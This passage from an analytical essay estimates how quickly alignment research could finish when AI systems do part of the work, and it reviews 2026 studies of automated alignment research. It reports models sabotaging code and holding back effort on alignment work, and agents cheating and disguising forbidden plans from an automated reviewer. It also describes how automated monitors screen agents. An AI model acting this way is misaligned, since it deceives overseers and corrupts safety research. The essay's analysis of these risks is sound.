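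Subtracting the percentages in the table from the alignment field's growth rate would be a mistake. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a proportional improvement, and say that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A chip company that wants to keep doubling never finishes, but an effort target is a finite total that already includes any extra work on the later problems.

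Suppose that researchers have solved a tenth of alignment's problems with 3,148 researcher-years of work, and that each further tenth takes 20% more work than the one before. The whole project then needs about 81,700 researcher-years, instead of the 31,500 it would need if every tenth took the same work. This larger total delays the baseline field's finish from 12.1 years to 17.1, but doesn't change the field's effective growth rate.

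Only someone who estimates the target from results so far needs this correction. The total for steam-engine safety already includes its difficult last stages, so a target based on it needs no adjustment. A low parallel exponent matters more for a distant target, because it makes every tenfold increase in the work take longer. At an exponent of 0.5, a tenfold increase in a large target adds 24 years instead of 12.

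### Newcomers and experience

Ord's essay also refers readers to *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks's 1975 book about managing software projects. Brooks is best known for his rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from people who would otherwise be working on it, and a larger team spends more time keeping its members informed.

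Whether Brooks's rule holds depends on how much work is left. Suppose a team of ten has three months of work left and takes on ten more people. Each newcomer needs three months of training, which takes up half of one existing member's time. After three months, the team has done only half the work. Twenty trained people then need another three weeks, so the project finishes three weeks late. With six months of work left, the same recruits would help the project finish three weeks early. Brooks's rule is therefore a weak argument against recruiting for a problem that will take decades, although it is a good reason not to delay recruiting until the last year.

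If nobody leaves an exponentially growing field, half its workforce has joined within the last doubling time. The table assumes, for illustration, that people need two years in the field before they become productive.

| | 21% growth | 50% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Half the workforce joined in the last | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| Average time in the field | 5.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Productive share of headcount | 68% | 44% |

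If each trainee takes a tenth of a productive researcher's time, supervision uses about 5% of the productive workforce's time at 21% growth and 12.5% at 50% growth. Departures make the shortage of experience worse. If a tenth of the workforce left each year and the field still grew by 21%, half its members would have joined in the last 2.3 years, and only 55% would be productive.

If the workforce grows steadily and nobody leaves, the productive workforce equals the headcount of two years earlier. In the baseline case, that is 410 people instead of 600, and it also grows by 21% a year. Reaching 10,000 productive researcher-years takes 9.1 years instead of 7.5, and reaching 100,000 takes 20.3 instead of 18.3. The delay can't exceed the two years of training, however large the target. Training adds no delay if the target is inferred from the fraction of the work already done, because trainees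 made up the same share of past effort. Excluding them reduces the effort to date and the target by the same proportion.

The training period may get longer, though. Bloom and colleagues cite research by Ben Jones, who found that inventors have become older by the time of their first patent and that research teams have grown. He argues that people have to learn increasingly more before they can add anything new. Alignment is young, so newcomers can probably still reach the frontier quickly. If training eventually took four years instead of two, the productive share at 21% growth would fall from 68% to 47%.

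Faster recruitment could also change what the field works on. In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord warns that rapid growth could alter a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse. Newcomers who outnumber their supervisors may pick problems that are easy to publish on, and they would still add to the headcount.

Training delays matter most when growth suddenly speeds up. In Dearnaley's proposal, five years of 50% growth raised total effort fourfold, compared with two and a half times at 20%. If every recruit needs two years of training, productive effort only triples over those five years, because the extra recruits contribute nothing until the third year.

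## What changes when AI systems do part of the research?

A human recruit needs training and supervision, but a company with one capable AI system can run thousands of copies as soon as it has enough computers. If AI systems can do alignment research, their labour could therefore grow much faster than any human workforce. To add AI labour to the formula, we need to measure it in the same unit as human work.

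A *researcher-equivalent* is the amount of AI labour that produces as much alignment research as one average full-time researcher. The AI can work alone or help people. Sixty AI systems that each match an average researcher count as 60 researcher-equivalents, and so does a tool that makes 600 researchers 10% more productive.

### Two workforces in one formula

Call the AI labour at the start A₀ and its continuous growth rate a. AI effort adds up in the same way as human effort, so the total after t years is

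effort added = (N₀/g) × (e^(gt) − 1) + (A₀/a) × (e^(at) − 1)

When the two growth rates differ, this equation can't be rearranged to give the date, so one has to try values of t until the total equals the remaining effort.

Suppose AI labour was worth 60 researchers in September 2025 and doubles every year, so a = ln(2) = 0.693. These figures are invented. The table combines them with the baseline human workforce.

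| September | People | AI labour (researcher-equivalents) | Work by people since 2025 | Work by AI since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 600 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2027 | 878 | 240 | 1,461 | 260 |
| 2030 | 1,556 | 1,920 | 5,016 | 2,683 |
| 2033 | 2,757 | 15,360 | 11,316 | 22,073 |
| 2035 | 4,036 | 61,440 | 18,028 | 88,553 |

If 100,000 researcher-years remain, the work takes 9.9 years instead of 18.3 and ends in August 2035. AI does 82% of it.

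AI labour starts at a tenth of the human workforce and overtakes it after 4.6 years. Human work ends up having little effect on the completion date. AI alone would need 10.2 years, so 17,600 researcher-years of human work bring completion forward by only about three months. Raising the growth rate of the human workforce from 21% to 50% a year saves 7.9 years when people do all the research, but less than one year when AI does part of it.

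Progress would look slow until near the end. Two years before completion, the field would have done less than a third of the work, and it would do about 45% in the last twelve months.

AI makes less difference to a small project because AI labour has less time to grow. With 10,000 researcher-years remaining, the wait falls from 7.5 years to 5.6, and people still do 60% of the work.

### How fast would AI labour grow?

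The next table shows how many years the field needs for 100,000 researcher-years, with the human workforce always growing at 21%.

| Annual growth of AI labour | AI starts at 6 researcher-equivalents | Starts at 60 | Starts at 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 18.3 | 17.8 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 12.9 | 9.9 | 6.7 |
| 200% | 8.8 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

If AI labour doubles every year, a tenfold error in its starting size moves the date by only about three years, because AI labour grows tenfold in that time. Doubling the target to 200,000 researcher-years adds 1.1 years, compared with 3.6 when people do all the work. But raising the annual growth of AI labour from 50% to 200% brings the date forward by five to nine years.

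The growth rate of AI labour is also the least certain number in the calculation. Rough counts of human researchers go back more than a decade, but there is no such series for AI work on alignment. Growth would depend on both better models and more computers, and it would have to continue until the project was finished. In the invented case, AI labour has grown almost a thousandfold by completion, to the equivalent of 57,000 researchers. If it instead doubled every year only until September 2030 and then stayed at 1,920 researcher-equivalents, the project would take 16.8 years, only a year and a half less than with people alone.

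### Work that has to stay with people

So far, AI can take over any part of the research. Suppose instead that people have to do some of it themselves, such as choosing the questions and checking the results. If h is the share of the remaining work that only people can do, they have hR researcher-years to get through, and completion can't come sooner than

minimum time = (1/g) × ln(1 + ghR/N₀)

If 100,000 researcher-years of work remain and people do 20% of it (h = 20%), their share is 20,000 researcher-years. With the workforce growing 21% a year, that takes them 10.5 years, even if AI does the other 80,000 instantly.

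| Share only people can do | Minimum years, people growing 21% | Minimum years, people growing 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 18.3 | 10.4 |

Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. The time taken by the other parts of a process limits how much speeding up one part can help. A constant workforce that had to do only a fifth of the work would finish in a fifth of the time, a saving of 80%. For a workforce with 21% growth, the saving is only 43%, because AI takes over work that a much larger future workforce would have done quickly.

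In the invented case, the minimum delays completion by about seven months, from 9.9 years to 10.5. The research would still take 10.5 years if AI labour tripled every year instead of doubling. Human workforce growth then matters again. With AI labour tripling, raising that growth from 21% to 50% shortens the research by 3.8 years.

The minimum is also somewhat optimistic, because it lets people do their share at any time. They can choose questions in advance, but they can't check results before the AI produces them. Suppose that every four researcher-years of AI work need one researcher-year of human checking soon afterward. For the first 7.3 years, the baseline workforce has time left over for its own research. After that, everyone is checking, any AI work beyond four times the human headcount piles up unchecked, and the whole project grows at 21% a year again. Completion takes 11.5 years.

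Something similar has already happened to programming at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint as Claude produced more code, and the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

### Why not delegate everything?

In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley writes that even if near-genius AI systems did most of the research, he would still have people come up with the ideas, plan and supervise the work, analyse and double-check the results, and replicate them independently. He adds that safety research tends to need a lot of this work when humanity's survival is at stake, so a human share of 20% may be too low. If AI did only the routine work, about half of the total by his estimates, people would still have 50,000 of the 100,000 researcher-years to do, which would take at least 14.8 years.

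His first reason is reliability. He doesn't expect the first AI systems near human level to be nearly dependable enough for work that everyone's life depends on, where an unnoticed mistake could be fatal. He also thinks that an imperfectly aligned system might deliberately slip something past its supervisors. Researchers have already seen models that were deliberately made misaligned sabotage code and hold back effort, specifically on alignment research. He concludes that this research needs more careful human supervision than any other kind, because it is about AI systems themselves.

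*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems could get alignment research wrong even without sabotaging it. Much of the research consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to judge, and AI systems could make systematic errors in them that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Everyone would then be confident in a wrong result, which is a different problem from finding no solution. In the two-workforce calculation, the flawed work would count in full towards the effort target.

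However, checking a result is often much easier than producing it. Dearnaley mentions this as a general finding of complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are to solve. If a person could check a year of AI research in a week, the baseline workforce could keep up with AI labour throughout the invented case. He also expects a sufficiently well-aligned system to look for holes in its own supervision and help close them, but a badly aligned one would try to appear just as helpful.

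AI systems can probably take over the mechanical part of replication. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. But a perfect rerun of a badly designed experiment gives the same misleading answer, so somebody still has to judge the design.

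### What AI systems could do in 2026

The best evidence that AI can do alignment research comes from Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score from several public benchmarks. It could then see what the other agents had tried and start again.

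The agents' scores rose on all ten faults. For each fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, which makes it less likely that the agents had only learned to pass particular tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method did better. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, against $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. (The $4 doesn't include the chips used for training.)

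The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted one idea and could not improve it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Because the scores were noisy and there were so many attempts, some of the winner's lead is luck. Leading researchers at AI companies might also have had better ideas.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. But people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks, and the agents only had to find a method that raised the score, so this result may not weaken the case for leaving the choice of questions to people.

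Chen and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Opus 4.8. The best set brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The test covered only the same ten faults, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

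Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on a different kind of task, investigating the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One question was about the characters that language models take on, which is close to alignment. The other was about detecting when a model is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional money for experiments. The papers' authors then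 reviewed what the agent wrote.

The agents' papers were both rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. But they dropped the ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

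Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the failures were probably not specific to one model or its software. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

I think the benchmark mostly explains the difference between the two studies' results. Opus 4.8 did well when it got a score within an hour showing whether an idea had worked, and badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. Some alignment work can be scored that quickly, but the work Dearnaley wants to keep with people mostly requires deciding what would count as an answer.

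### How much is this in researcher-years?

A company's own records are another possible source for the size of the AI workforce. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) presents an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One step below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

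According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and no part was fully autonomous. Anthropic produced these figures from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

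The rise from 1% to 26% can't serve as the growth rate of AI labour. A share can't exceed 100%, which is less than two doublings away, but the amount of work can keep growing. The share also covers all of Anthropic's AI development, most of which isn't alignment.

About 30,000 AI agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. In a sample week in July, safety took about 6% of the computing power for AI research and about 12% of the part that AI directed. Multiplying 30,000 by 12% doesn't show that Anthropic has 3,600 AI safety researchers, six times the baseline human workforce, because the 12% is a share of computing power and one agent may do far less than a researcher, or far more. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally,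 so the safety shares are probably too low.

According to the same records, an automated monitor screens every action the agents take, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Only about 50 cases a week reach a person. This monitoring is for dangerous behaviour, not research mistakes, but it shows that a company with 30,000 agents already leaves nearly all of one kind of checking to AI.

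The most independent measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Other researchers can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

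If alignment research had sped up by the same factor, and entirely because of AI, the 726 people in the baseline field in September 2026 would have had AI help equal to the work of about 650 more researchers, compared with only 120 in the invented case. If that help started at 650 and doubled every year, the field would finish the 100,000 researcher-years more than two years earlier, after about 7.6 years. But METR measured progress in capabilities at one company, whose staff use models that most alignment researchers don't have.

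Staff estimates of their own productivity are an even less reliable guide. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Taken literally, that would add 11 researcher-equivalents per person, yet the models improved only about 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures cover different periods, since the 12 refers to a recent model and the 1.9 to a whole year. People may also overestimate their own gains, or they may finish tasks much faster and then wait for experiments. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed in a reply to METR that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

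None of these sources gives a count of researcher-equivalents for alignment. Producing one would require measuring how much more alignment research a team completes with AI than without it, including research that no benchmark can score. The count would also have to allow for duplication. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods that agents proposed to counter flattery relied on the same basic technique, so a thousand copies of one model may add much less than a thousand different researchers.

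Faster alignment research also helps less if AI speeds up capabilities research even more. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show which of the two gains more. Chen and colleagues worry that capabilities research will, because feedback is easier to get there. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but the more dangerous faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Testing one fix for such a fault could take many long runs, no matter how many agents were available to propose others.
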